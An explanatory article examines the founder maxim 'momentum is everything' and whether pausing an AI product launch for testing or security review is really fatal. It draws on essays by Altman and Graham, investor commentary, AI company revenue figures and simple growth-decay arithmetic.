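# "Momentum is everything": why AI startups say that slowing down to ship carefully is fatal, and what critics reply

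## What do founders mean by "momentum is everything"?

"Momentum is everything" is a maxim among technology founders and their investors. By momentum they mean the tendency of a growing company to keep growing, because success attracts users, staff and money. They also warn that when growth stops, the users, staff and money leave together, and the company may never get them back. In artificial intelligence, the maxim has become an argument about when to release, or "ship", a product. Its proponents say that a young AI company that pauses to test and secure its product will lose its market to a rival that does not pause. Critics reply that rushed products can hurt people who have no stake in either company, and that each company's hurry makes the others less careful.

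The phrase comes from Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. In 2015 he was president of Y Combinator, a programme that invests in new companies in batches and coaches them for a few months. On 20 August that year he published a blog post, *The Post-YC Slump*, to explain why promising companies stalled after leaving the programme. In it he wrote, "Momentum is everything in a startup." The post mentions neither AI nor safety. Founders still share the passage containing that sentence. *Quote on momentum in startups by Sam Altman* (2020), a post on the founders' forum Indie Hackers, consists of the passage and a link to the original.

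### Startups and ordinary businesses

*Startup = Growth* (Graham, 2012) defines a startup as a company "designed to grow fast", which excludes most new companies. The essay, by Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham, is the closest thing to a founding text for the view that momentum is everything. Graham argued that to grow very large, a company must make something many people want and be able to reach and serve all of them. A barbershop meets only the first condition, since few people travel far for a haircut, and software that teaches Tibetan to Hungarian speakers meets only the second. But these limits also protect companies from competition, so a barber competes with the barbers nearby, while a search engine competes worldwide.

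Investors add to the pressure. A venture capital fund buys shares in young companies and gets its money back when one of them lists on the stock market or another firm buys it. Graham asked why no similar funds rely on dividends from steady businesses. He answered that the people who control a private company can too easily siphon off its revenue while reporting little profit, so an investor who relied on dividends would have to watch the books closely. When the return comes from selling shares, founders cannot enrich themselves without enriching the fund. The fund therefore looks for companies whose value might multiply, and a founder who takes its money has more or less agreed to try to build one.

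Until revenue covers costs, such a company lives on its cash, and the time before the cash runs out is its runway. In *Unit Economics*, another 2015 post, Altman wrote that spending $2 million a month with $100 million in the bank is fine, but spending $1 million a month with $3 million in the bank is "really bad". The first company has fifty months of runway and the second has three. A three-month security review would be an inconvenience for the first, but the second would have no money left by the end of it. Whether a startup can wait therefore depends on its runway, even before considering competitors.

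The argument also relies on the terms "product-market fit" and "moat." A product has product-market fit when it meets a demand strong enough to sustain growth. The investor Andrew Chen assumes that most startups fail before they reach it. A moat is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's customers, such as a trusted brand or a network effect, where a service becomes more useful as more people join. Clever features make a poor moat when AI has made software easy to write. According to an article on NYU's entrepreneurship site, a motivated competitor can quickly reach 80 percent parity, and the advantages a company can still defend are distribution and brand.

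The slogan tends to blur two kinds of AI company. An application startup builds a product for a particular job, such as writing code or answering customers' calls, usually on top of a model rented from another company. A frontier lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general models itself. The labs often supply the startups and also compete with them; Vivek Haldar, a software engineer who writes about the industry, points to the big model vendors' push into finance, law and healthcare. The early momentum texts addressed ordinary startups, and OpenAI did not follow them closely. In *Sam Altman lists the startup rules ChatGPT maker OpenAI broke*, Mollman (2023) reported that Altman had listed the rules his lab ignored on its way to a valuation of nearly $30 billion.

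Slowing down to ship carefully means spending time before or during a launch on testing, security review, outside evaluation or limited access, in order to reduce harm. An application startup might check that one customer cannot read another's data, pay outsiders to try to break in, and admit a few hundred users before it admits everyone. A frontier lab has to do that work and also find out what the model can do, such as whether it will help a stranger write malicious software. Then it has to build safeguards and let other people try to defeat them. OpenAI's release of its image generator DALL·E 2 is a mild early example. Altman announced a "research launch" in April 2022 and hoped for a full product launch that summer. In between, the company planned to work with a larger group of researchers and artists on how to minimise the downsides, and to give the public some time to adapt.

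### Growth as the measure of everything

Graham's essay gave startups a weekly growth target. He wrote that a good rate during the Y Combinator programme is 5 to 7 percent a week, and that a company that manages only 1 percent probably has not yet worked out what it is doing. (At 7 percent a week, a company grows more than thirtyfold in a year.) He advised founders to pick a rate they think they can hit, judge every decision by whether it helps them hit it, and treat a missed target as a failure at the only thing that mattered that week.

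Graham's rule allows spending that helps growth later. A founder may hire a programmer who adds nothing to this week's growth, provided that the hire doesn't make the company miss its numbers now and the founder is worried enough about missing them later. By the same reasoning, a founder could justify a security review as protection for next year's growth, but not a safety test that protects only people who will never be customers. Graham's footnote on what the rule forbids covers tricks such as counting inactive users as active because, he says, founders who do this mislead themselves.

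Still, Graham thought the danger of growing slowly depended on a company's finances and market. He warned that if a company has a good idea but grows too slowly, competitors will grow instead, and he thought this particularly dangerous where network effects are strong. He was less worried about a profitable startup that turns down investors and grows on its own revenue. "Growing slower might be slightly dangerous," he wrote, "but chances are it wouldn't kill them." That exception leaves out the many startups that can't fund themselves.

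Altman made the doctrine stricter and put more emphasis on morale than on arithmetic. His *Startup Advice* (2013) includes "Momentum is critical. Don't lose it" in a list of 95 maxims, the last of which says that all the rules can probably be broken, though probably not all at once. In *Lecture 2*, a talk to Stanford students, Altman (2014) called momentum the "prime directive" of running a startup. He said that a winning team feels good and keeps winning, while a team that has not won for some time loses heart and keeps losing. If a startup slows down, things "snowball downwards" (VoiceTube's transcript). People become unhappy, start to quarrel over what to do, and quit. Graham had made a similar argument in an earlier essay, saying that startups officially die because the money runs out or a founder leaves, but that the underlying cause is usually that they have become demoralised.

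Altman said in the lecture that for most software startups, keeping momentum means continuing to grow, but for hardware startups it means not letting the ship date slip. A company with nothing yet on sale has no growth to measure, so it has to use the ship date instead. A lab with a finished but unreleased model is arguably in the same position. Altman's remark is about as close as the early texts come to saying that a late launch is itself a loss of momentum. But he also told the students that they must move fast and be obsessed with quality, and that the hard part is doing both.

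### What the slump was about

The 2015 post is based on a pattern that Altman and his partners had noticed. At the end of each batch, they judged that about a quarter of the companies were on a path to becoming multibillion-dollar businesses, but only a handful became one. Growth was exponential during the programme, then went flat a few months afterwards.

Altman blamed what he called fake work, effort that feels productive but does nothing for growth. His two worst cases were raising money and getting personal press. He ranked building and selling as the most useful tasks and put interviewing lots of lawyers near the bottom. He does not mention testing, security or harm to users in the post, so anyone who cites it against safety work is extending his argument. That extension has some basis, because the excuses he had heard from companies that went on to disappoint included "We're cleaning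 up our technical debt", which means repairing shortcuts in the code. Newman's *Sam Altman of Y Combinator*, a news report from the same month, listed this among five signs of fake work. Reading that would probably discourage a founder from spending a month on code that already seems to run.

The pattern is weaker evidence than the post makes it sound. Altman also observed there that a very small startup can grow by force of will even with a bad product, but only for a few months. Some of the companies that flattened out may therefore have lost momentum because few people wanted what they sold, in which case moving faster would not have helped. In *Before Growth*, published in January 2016, Altman complained that Silicon Valley had taken growth targets to an "unhealthy extreme" and said that founders should first build something some users love. More recently, in *The Post-YC Slump*, John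 Jeong, a founder who went through Y Combinator, described a period when he and his co-founder wanted to ship features, recruit and run advertisements all at once. It "felt like momentum", he writes, "But it wasn't."

Altman (2015) made the most absolute statements in *Startup Playbook*, which gathered Y Combinator's advice into one document in November 2015. "I have never, not once, seen a slow-moving founder be really successful," Altman wrote. He added that even companies building rockets and nuclear reactors move fast, and that every failing company has a favorite explanation for why it doesn't need to. He considered it a trap to worry early about how a product will work at massive scale, and could name only one recent startup that technical debt had killed, the social network Friendster. Yet he also wrote that "99% of startups die from suicide, not murder", so founders should ignore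 competitors 99 percent of the time.

### The version for AI

That last piece of advice has not carried over to AI. Bryan Kim works for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in consumer AI companies. In *In Consumer AI, Momentum Is the Moat*, Kim (2025) argues that these companies currently have no moat, or lasting protection from competitors, because the underlying models change every month and many startups build similar products, sometimes on the same model. He says they are left to compete on velocity, "how fast you can launch, gain traction, and seize mindshare". He compares the startups to a flock of pigeons thrown into the air, where even a bird above the clouds has to flap harder than the rest. He names Perplexity, Lovable, Replit and ElevenLabs as companies that understand this and are pulling away.

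So "momentum" has two meanings, and the harm from a pause depends on which is meant. Altman means something internal to the company, so a team that spends six weeks on security and regards the result as a win might lose very little of it. Kim means a lead over other companies, which can keep releasing products during those six weeks, whatever the team's morale. He does not discuss safety testing, and most of his essay concerns publicity: hackathons, launch videos and joint promotions. One of the examples he counts as marketing resembles a test. The startup Genspark invited the public to break its AI agent and shared a $10,000 prize pool among those who found the most creative or insightful failures.

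Other investors looking at the same market are less sure. Amjad Ahmad, a managing partner at the venture firm 500 Global, recalls in *Faster Builds. Faster Erosion* (2026) that for a decade each shipping cycle put a startup further ahead of its rivals. Now he sees a startup ship in March, an established company match it in May, and three more startups do so within six months. If copying is that quick, a lead of a few weeks is easy to lose, as Kim says, but it was also worth less to begin with. Steve Blank, who teaches and invests in startups, goes further and recommends a pause. In *Your Startup Is Probably Dead On Arrival* (2026), he tells founders whose companies are more than two years old that the company will die unless they stop coding, recruiting and raising money and take stock of what has changed.

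### Three claims in one slogan

People who repeat the slogan may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

Graham, Altman and Kim all hold that delay harms a startup, and critics of fast shipping can agree. They disagree about how much harm it does, which depends on the startup's runway, network effects and how close its nearest rival is.

Altman comes closest to saying that delay is usually fatal, but he describes a long loss of growth across a whole company, which is much more serious than a launch that slips by a month. His examples are also less bleak than his rule. In the slump post, he wrote that many Y Combinator companies learn their lesson after "a year or two in the wilderness", though for some it is too late by then. In the Stanford lecture, he said that Facebook's growth slowed in 2008 and recovered after Mark Zuckerberg set up a team to work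 on it. *How to Move Fast*, from the investment firm NFX, says that the traits that predict founders' success "all boil down to one thing: speed". This is a strong claim about which founders succeed, but it doesn't say that a pause is fatal.

None of the texts from Graham to Kim says that the warning against slowing down also applies to delays for safety. A less central source comes close to saying so. In the 2026 blog post *Speed Is the Only Strategy*, alexcloudstar compares a founder who spent three months on architecture, comprehensive tests and documentation with one who launched an ugly product in nine days, and sides with the second. Both products were tools for scheduling posts on X, where a bug does limited harm. Altman's line about rockets and reactors applies more widely, but he was saying that such companies manage to be quick, and he did not say that they skip their checks. Five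 months before the slump post, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence and to require safeguards during development, "given how disastrous a bug could be". Dataconomy's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) dates that earlier post to the first week of March that year.

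## Why would a short delay kill an AI company?

A few weeks of testing rarely bankrupt a company by themselves, so people who call delay fatal are assuming that something else happens in those weeks. For instance, a better model comes out or a supplier launches its own version of the product, and the startup then misses the growth it needed to raise more money. Founders and investors describe six such mechanisms. Most of them make a delay damaging, and whether it is fatal depends largely on how much cash the company has left.

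### New models make the product look old

Elena Verna is head of growth at Lovable, a Swedish startup whose software builds apps from descriptions in plain English. In *The Product-Market Fit Treadmill*, she writes that companies used to reach product-market fit once and live off it for a few years, but AI companies have to keep winning it back. Every few months a lab releases a more capable model, so features that impressed customers last quarter become ordinary, and customers' expectations rise about as quickly. The company has to rework its product, marketing and sales pitch just to get back to where it was. Verna writes that companies are all moving fast without building on their earlier gains.

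Verna put the length of this cycle at three months in an interview for Lenny's Newsletter's *The new AI growth playbook for 2026*, and at one month in a later conference talk summarised by SaaStr. A six-week security review would take up half of the longer cycle and more than all of the shorter one. But these are impressions, and Lovable's sales don't look like those of a company that keeps losing its market. Verna told The Product Podcast that she didn't feel Lovable had product-market fit yet, even with revenue well over $100 million. Its annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its current subscriptions) was $500 million by June 2026, according to Stan's *Lovable* (2026), and $600 million by September, according to Constantin's *Now you can have an agent navigate it* (2026).

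A new model can also rescue a product. Early versions of Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, were too limited for developers to depend on. The VC Corner's *The Framework Every AI Founder Is Missing* dates Cursor's take-off to June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Cursor's product stayed the same, but the new model could handle real coding work. The company's annual recurring revenue passed $1 billion in late 2025 and roughly doubled within a quarter. However, a startup has to find a new product if the next model will do the same job unaided.

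Verna now gives more credit to the market. In *How did Lovable grow so fast?* (2026), she compares Lovable to a raft on a raging river, with the river, or market, supplying most of the speed. Shipping quickly is one of seven things she thinks a company needs to stay afloat, and she puts a product that people love ahead of it.

The treadmill is most dangerous to a company whose pause keeps it from adopting a new model. A team can often hold back one risky feature and still switch models, although it then has to test the new model too. Obsolescence also tends to take longer than a security review. Blank, who tells founders of older companies to stop and take stock, gives the example of Chris, a founder who had worked on autonomous vehicles for years while paying little attention to the outside world. Meanwhile, the war in Ukraine had spawned dozens of competitors, some with larger and better-funded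 teams. Blank thinks Chris's five-year investment in software looks less unique every day, but a few weeks of inattention would not have caused that.

### The supplier launches its own version

A lab that rents its model to startups can see which uses are popular, build its own tool for the most popular one, and add it to a subscription that many people already pay for. Customers then have less reason to pay the startup as well. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software. It included the tool in a $17-a-month plan, and engineers posted that they were cancelling Cursor and Lovable, according to Shibu (2026), in *This Executive of a $6.6 Billion AI Startup*. Verna said she worries more about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Apple than about new startups because those four companies already reach so many people. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users at the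 time.

This has affected Cursor more than Lovable. In June 2025 Cursor looked safe. *From Demos to Deals* (Tan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) noted that Microsoft and OpenAI both had competing products, but neither had stalled Cursor. Its four authors, who like Kim work at a16z, explained that large companies split their attention while a startup can concentrate on shipping the best product. A year later Cursor's market share had fallen from 41 to 26 percent, according to *市场份额从41%掉到26%，Cursor凭什么还值600亿？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone. Price is a better explanation for the fall than a pause for testing, which is unlikely because Cursor was famous for its speed. *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some businesses moved to Claude Code after Cursor raised its prices, and that others left both for open-source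 tools that cut their bills by up to 97 percent.

An AI company in third place may find little business left to win. Businesses spent $34 billion on AI coding in 2026, and two companies took 70 percent of it, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026).

Lovable is less exposed because engineers were the ones cancelling, and Stan reported that 80 percent of the people who build with Lovable are not technical. The investor Mark Cuban has argued, according to Constantin's *Mark Cuban* (2026), that Lovable and Replit, a similar service, can survive competition from the labs if they own the customer's whole workflow as well as the code. Tan and colleagues add that a lab is unlikely to spend months fitting its product to each business customer's policies and systems.

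A startup seldom knows when its supplier will launch a competing product. If the launch is equally likely to fall in any week of the coming year, a four-week delay has about a one in thirteen chance of letting the supplier launch first. Otherwise the startup still launches first, but its lead is four weeks shorter. A delay could kill a company whose only asset is launching before its supplier, but that company would have been in trouble a month later anyway.

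### Attention goes to whoever launches first

Dozens of startups sell nearly identical products to the same business buyers, who can't test them all. According to Tan and colleagues, buyers want a credible supplier, so being the first to look like one is very valuable. A startup that becomes known early wins customers, whose recommendations bring more customers, while later arrivals have to explain how they are different. Cursor became so well known that the design company Canva expects applicants for technical jobs to know how to use it.

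Consumer startups compete for attention more directly. Kim gives the example of Manus, a Chinese startup with a general-purpose AI assistant, whose four-minute demonstration on X and YouTube drew more than half a million views. A company can publish a video like this while it is still testing the product or admitting a small group of users. It can therefore get publicity while releasing carefully, provided that people don't lose interest before they can try the product.

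This mechanism is strongest when a category is new, the products are hard to tell apart and the buyer will choose only once. It weakens after the first launch. chiefmartec's *"More, faster!" — not always better, and can actually be worse* points out that each new feature requires customers, partners and analysts to revise their idea of what the company does, and they can't do that as fast as AI lets programmers ship. Delaying the twentieth feature by a month therefore loses much less attention than delaying the first product. A startup that delays its first launch might lose a few large customers for good, but that would kill it only if there were no other customers to find.

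### Early users become hard to move

Launching early also gives a company more time to become hard to replace. Customers generate data as they use the product, and the company can use that data to train its models and learn which model to use for which task, according to GTMnow's *Product-Market Fit Has Always Been a Treadmill*. People also get used to the product, and businesses connect it to their other software. Tan and colleagues describe Tennr, a startup that handles patient referrals and has connected its product to a long list of old fax and healthcare systems. A clinic that has already connected its systems to Tennr has little reason to do the same for a rival that arrives six weeks later.

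Habit seems to keep customers less reliably than integration does. Ma Zheyuan, an AI product manager, explained to Leiphone why Cursor was still worth $60 billion. He said that competition among coding tools depends less on having the best model than on getting into programmers' muscle memory first, and that Cursor had done this three years earlier. But Cursor had since lost more than a third of its market share, so many programmers must have changed their habits.

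A delay of weeks shortens the period in which all this accumulates, which hurts the company but doesn't kill it. Some of the work also can't begin until the checks are done. Ahmad, the investor at 500 Global, says that large companies want consistent results, managed risk and audit trails before they renew a contract. In SaaStr's summary of her talk, Verna listed security and compliance among the advantages that still last, because they are slow and expensive to build. A company that pauses to get them right is therefore building a lasting advantage.

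### Investors disagree about whether speed is a moat

Kim's claim divided investors, including some at his own firm. Investing 101's *Momentum != Moat* was a reply to a tweet in which he called momentum "the only moat" for now. Alex Immerman, a general partner at a16z, preferred to call it a boat that gets a company to where it can build lasting defenses. *Do something important, quickly* quotes Immerman with approval and adds that most people who talk about momentum really mean speed, which a company can have while making no progress or heading for failure. In *Why AI moats still matter (and how they've changed)*, David Haber, another a16z investor, distinguishes being different from being defensible. A voice agent that speaks fifty languages around the clock is different, but a rival may be able to build one too.

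Kim and Immerman disagree less than their slogans suggest. Investing 101 notes that Kim went on to say early attention earns a company the right to build more traditional moats later, which is close to what Immerman thinks. But they leave open how long a company has to build those moats, and a founder deciding whether to spend six weeks on security needs to know that more than whether momentum is itself a moat.

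Ahmad objects that in the companies he has followed, teams ship quickly, reliability lags behind, and users leave about as fast as they arrive. He thinks most AI startups that seem to be growing rapidly after six months turn out after eighteen to have been a feature of someone else's product. If he is right that rivals can copy almost anything in weeks, a careful company can copy them too. It can then erase a competitor's six-week lead, unless the competitor uses that time to sign long contracts or connect its product to customers' systems.

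Ahmad's main example is Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers and passed $200 million in annual recurring revenue within three years. He credits its reliability, since lawyers can't risk a wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also list Harvey among companies that used early momentum to establish a brand. Harvey may well have had both reliability and early momentum, and we can't tell from its success which it could have done without.

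### Staff prefer a company that is winning

Altman's warning that a startup will lose its people if it stops winning is also part of the argument about AI companies. Employees hold shares that are worth something only if the company grows, and good engineers have other offers. When growth slows, the shares look less valuable and some people leave, which slows the company further.

There is little evidence that a short delay would make an AI company lose staff or recruits. *Momentum is the Moat*, by a former employee of the book-summary app Blinkist, recalls that when the app's revenue began to triple each year, "great people wanted to join", and their work brought in more revenue. The post applies this lesson to today's AI companies. Lovable fits the same pattern, as it was growing quickly in early 2026 and, Shibu reported, planned to go from 146 to 350 employees. But neither case shows people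 leaving because a company paused, and a month of testing won't necessarily put off recruits who were attracted by years of growth.

Some people also choose an employer for its caution. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, according to The State of AI, and resigned in September with a public warning about the risks. He said that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. Hurrying can therefore drive staff away from a frontier lab too. A short delay seems unlikely to kill a company through lost staff unless the company is already demoralised or depends on one or two people who are about to leave.

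### The next round depends on recent growth

A short delay can most easily kill a startup by disrupting its fundraising. A startup that spends more than it earns has to raise money every year or two, and investors look closely at its recent growth. If a pause stalls that growth just before the founders try to raise money, they may get worse terms, or get no funding and run out of cash.

Investors also now expect faster growth. A startup used to be ready for a Series A, its first large round of venture capital, if it reached $1 million in annual recurring revenue within a year of starting to charge. That pace was below the median among the AI companies that Tan and colleagues had seen at that stage, and the fastest were growing more than tenfold a year. Kim tweeted that $2 million in three months used to be impressive and "Now we expect it within ten days." But investors look at more than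 growth. Immerman's interview in Sourcery's *Inside a16z's $22B AUM Growth Fund* also covers engagement, retention and profit margins, and a buggy product does badly on retention.

Fast growth can bring a startup a lot of money. Investors valued Lovable at $1.8 billion in 2025, at $6.6 billion a few months later and at $13.3 billion in August 2026, when it raised another $400 million, according to PCWPlus' *400 millió dollárt kapott az egyik legnagyobb vibe coding startup*. That money could pay for a long security review, which is unaffordable only for startups that haven't yet raised such a round.

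Suppose that a company growing tenfold a year stops growing for six weeks and then resumes at the same rate. It ends the year at about seven and a half times its starting revenue instead of ten. Investors would notice, but many would still want to talk to it. Believers in momentum, however, deny that growth would resume at the old rate. A delay before the first launch is different, because there is no growth to interrupt yet. A company that launches a month late and then grows quickly can still meet Kim's ten-day standard, if he is counting from launch, but it has used up a month of cash.

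Suppose a startup has six months of cash left. It needs three months of sales after launch to convince investors and two more to close the round, which leaves one month to spare. With a six-week delay, it would run out of money before the new investment arrived. It might survive by cutting costs or borrowing from its existing investors, but in this case the warning that a delay is fatal is close to literally true. The other mechanisms mostly kill a company by weakening its growth shortly before it needs to raise money, so that it runs out of cash.

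### Frontier labs have more cash and larger promises

A frontier lab is unlikely to run out of money during a safety test, but its spending commitments make a delay difficult. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and brought in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which discusses the company's filing to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company has committed to at least $475 billion of cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion when chip leases are included. It owes much of that whether or not anyone uses its models. About 80 percent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, and much of its revenue is under contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic warns in the filing,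 "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

So the commitments are about six times the cash, and the lab needs years of growth to meet them. Losing customers steadily would be dangerous, but a model that arrives a month late is a smaller problem, because customers keep paying for the old one. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had a weak third quarter, with users disliking several releases while OpenAI's Astra impressed them. Anthropic's revenue still rose 45 percent in those three months, to $16.8 billion, which he considers poor by the company's own standards.

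Customers move between labs. From February to June 2026 Claude Code far outgrew its rivals, but in the four weeks to 10 August it grew 5.2 percent while OpenAI's Codex grew 20.8 percent, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). The article adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how many of the new Codex users will become large business accounts. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from before the slowdown, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months. Taken literally, this means a month's delay uses up about 6 to 11 percent of a lead. But the note also argues that businesses have built Claude Code too deeply into their systems to replace it whenever a better model appears.

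Cheap competitors also put pressure on prices. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer for each use. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) lists keeping customers away from such models among the labs' reasons to hurry. A lab can charge more only while its model is clearly better, and a delay gives the free models time to catch up. Kahn notes that Anthropic's filing names forced price cuts as a risk. Price pressure would reduce profits gradually, and the effect would probably be small after a few weeks.

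Stock market listings also make timing matter. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a listing. Some analysts argued that going first could be decisive because investors might not want two huge AI offerings at once, according to Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic published its filing in October, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow next year. A delayed model or a weak quarter just before the sale could lower the price by billions of dollars, though the company would still be in business. Caution may also lower the share price directly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which has to weigh its stated mission against shareholders' interests, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might value it less for that reason.

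Labs also face a version of the treadmill that application startups mostly don't. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's central plan is to have AI do more and more of the work of improving AI, and the filing says that the business will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Suppose two labs follow the same accelerating path, but one starts four weeks late. It stays four weeks behind, but as progress speeds up, those four weeks make a larger difference in what the models can do. The delay itself grows only if the leader uses its advantage to gain something extra, such as more customers or computing power. If that happened, a few weeks could matter far more to a frontier lab than one would expect from its bank balance.

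## Does a company's growth behave like momentum that runs down?

In physics, a moving object keeps its momentum until a force acts on it, so a puck on perfectly smooth ice would slide forever. Founders use the word to mean nearly the opposite, something that fades unless people keep working at it. In a 2018 talk at Y Combinator, whose transcript appeared as *How to succeed with a startup* (2022), Altman said that for the first few years a founder never gets to take a foot off the gas. The analogy fits that claim, since a car slows when the driver lifts off. Altman added, "If you lose momentum, it's very difficult to get it back." The analogy doesn't support this second claim, which needs evidence about companies, because a stopped car can pull away again with the same engine.

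Altman was again talking mostly about morale. He said that people in a company with momentum do better work than they thought they could, and that founders should maintain that momentum by arranging wins at short, predictable intervals. He offered no figures, and morale is hard to measure. But in the 2014 Stanford lecture, as AlleyWatch reported it, he also told students that getting the product right at the beginning "is the best way not to lose momentum later".

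The statistical version of the claim is easier to check. It holds that growth rates fade over time, and that a company that has stopped growing tends not to start again. If demoralised teams do keep losing, the growth figures should also show one slow year after another.

### What a delay costs on paper

Suppose first that growth never fades. Graham calculated that a startup earning $1,000 a month and growing 5 percent a week would earn $25 million a month four years later. If it stops growing for four weeks and then resumes the same growth, it will be about 18 percent smaller on any later date than it would otherwise have been, because 1 ÷ 1.05⁴ is about 0.82. After four years, the shortfall is more than $4 million a month, but the company still reaches $25 million a month four weeks late. The shortfall is the better measure of the harm if a rival is growing in the meantime, and the delay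 is the better measure if the company has the market to itself.

A lasting slowdown is much worse than a pause. If the same startup grew 4 percent a week instead of 5 for all four years, it would end up earning about $3.5 million a month, 86 percent less. A founder who dreads slowing down may be picturing a review process that slows every future release, which is a much better reason for fear than one late launch.

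Real growth does fade. In a simple model, the growth rate at time t is g·e^(−kt), where g is the starting rate and k determines how quickly it falls. Adding up this rate over all future time gives g/k, so the company levels off at e^(g/k) times its starting size. Suppose a company starts at a pace that would triple its size in a year (g = ln 3, about 1.10) and its growth rate falls 30 percent each year (k = −ln 0.7, about 0.36). It levels off at about 22 times its starting size.

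How much a delay hurts a company depends on why its growth fades. Growth may fade as the company ages, for example because it sells to the easiest customers first and each later one takes more effort. In that case, a delay moves the whole growth curve later but leaves the final size unchanged. Growth may instead follow the market's calendar, for example because buyers are choosing suppliers this year and fewer will be looking next year. A company that waits then misses the fastest growth and starts at the slower rate, so a delay of d years multiplies its final size by exp[−(g/k)(1 − e^(−kd))].

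| Why growth fades | One month's delay | Three months' delay |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own age | Same final size, one month late | Same final size, three months late |
| The market's calendar, for the company above | 9 percent smaller | 23 percent smaller |
| The market's calendar, with a tenfold yearly pace that halves every six months | 17 percent smaller | 39 percent smaller |

For a short delay on the market's calendar, the loss is close to g × d, the growth the company would have had in those weeks. How quickly growth fades hardly affects it. If each year's rate were 85 percent of the last instead of 70, the company would level off at about 860 times its starting size instead of 22, but the loss from a month's delay would still be about 9 percent. Timing matters more. The loss from the same delay three years later would be only about 3 percent, so on this model a pause does the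 most harm when a market is opening up.

These losses are large enough to worry an investor, but a company that ends up 9 or even 39 percent smaller is still in business. A delay is fatal only if it uses up the company's cash or lets a rival shut the company out of the market.

A startup that spends $75,000 a week and takes in $25,000, with revenue growing 5 percent a week, will cover its costs after 23 weeks, having used up about $690,000. If revenue stands still for the first four weeks, the startup loses another $200,000 and needs about $890,000 in all. It survives the pause if it has $1 million in the bank, but with $800,000 it runs out of money about seven weeks before it would have broken even.

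### How fast growth fades in practice

Investors measure fading with growth endurance, which is this year's growth rate divided by last year's. The 70 percent in the example comes from Bessemer Venture Partners, a venture firm with a large portfolio of cloud companies, which sell software over the internet by subscription. D'Onofrio and Ding (2021), in *Scaling to $100 Million*, examined that portfolio from 2010 to mid-2021 and found growth endurance of about 70 percent for private companies. For public ones it was about 80 percent. Companies with $1 million to $10 million in annual recurring revenue grew by nearly 200 percent a year on average, and those above $50 million by 60 percent. (Investors apply the 70 percent to ordinary percentages, so 200 percent growth becomes 140 percent. The formula above applies it to a continuously compounding rate, which makes growth fade somewhat faster.)

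Another firm, Scale Venture Partners, uses 85 percent as its rule of thumb but concedes that the rule doesn't work for companies with less than $10 million in revenue. Many of the startups warned about losing momentum are smaller than that.

Successful AI companies start faster than earlier companies did, but their growth seems to fade at about the same rate. In *The State of AI 2025* (Bennett, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), Bessemer's investors sorted 20 AI startups into two groups. The ten fastest, called Supernovas, averaged about $40 million in annual recurring revenue in their first year of sales and $125 million in their second. Two years give only one growth rate, so it's too early to say how well their growth lasts. The rest, called Shooting Stars, averaged $3 million, $12 million, $40 million and $103 million in their first four years, according to the slides for the same report,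 *State of AI* (Dholakia, Droesch and colleagues, 2025). Their revenue grew 300 percent, then 233 percent, then about 158 percent, so their growth endurance (each year's growth rate as a share of the previous year's) was 78 percent and then 68 percent.

Bennett and colleagues nevertheless proposed a more optimistic target for founders, which was to quadruple revenue each year for two years, then triple it each year for three. They admitted in a footnote that nobody had five years of data yet. They also warned that fast early sales can be misleading because customers can switch easily. *Revenue Durability is Failing in the Age of AI*, a 2026 article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, is harsher. It forecasts that many of today's fastest-growing AI companies will slow down like the payments company Bill.com, whose growth fell from 90 percent in 2021 to 12 percent.

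All these figures have survivor bias, because investors measure companies that they picked and that lasted. D'Onofrio and Ding wrote that their sample was not random and that the largest companies in it were there because they had succeeded. Bennett and colleagues chose their 20 startups for their fast growth and durability. Bessemer's newest list, the AI 100 of November 2026, covers only the top hundred private AI companies (Buchanan, 2026, *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined*).

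Leaving out failed companies makes growth look more durable than it is. It also excludes the companies that matter most for the claim about pauses. These averages would omit a startup that stopped for a security review and never recovered, as well as one that rushed out a broken product and lost its customers.

AI companies' growth looks less dramatic in broader samples. Standard Metrics' *Private Market Report 2025 Year in Review* (2026) draws on accounts that more than 10,000 startups shared with their investors. Among companies with $1 million to $20 million in revenue, the median AI company grew 73 percent in the year to the end of 2025, and the median non-AI company grew 39 percent. Above $20 million, the median AI company grew only slightly faster than the median non-AI company, at 30 percent compared with 27 percent. Only the top tenth grew at astonishing rates.

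### The company's clock or the market's

A pause hurts a company much more if growth depends on when the market is buying, and there is some evidence that in AI it does. Standard Metrics found that smaller AI companies grew slightly faster than others in early 2023. The advantage then disappeared for 18 months and came back strongly from late 2024. The company's analysts reasoned that if AI startups were simply better built, their advantage would have risen steadily as more of them matured. They think a better explanation is that buyers rushed in, stopped to review their budgets, and then started spending again.

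Another lull may have begun in 2026. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that spending by the heaviest corporate buyers of AI peaked in July. The figures come from transactions at more than 85,000 American businesses that use Ramp, a payment card and expense management company. A slowdown like that affects application startups and frontier labs at the same time, whatever their age.

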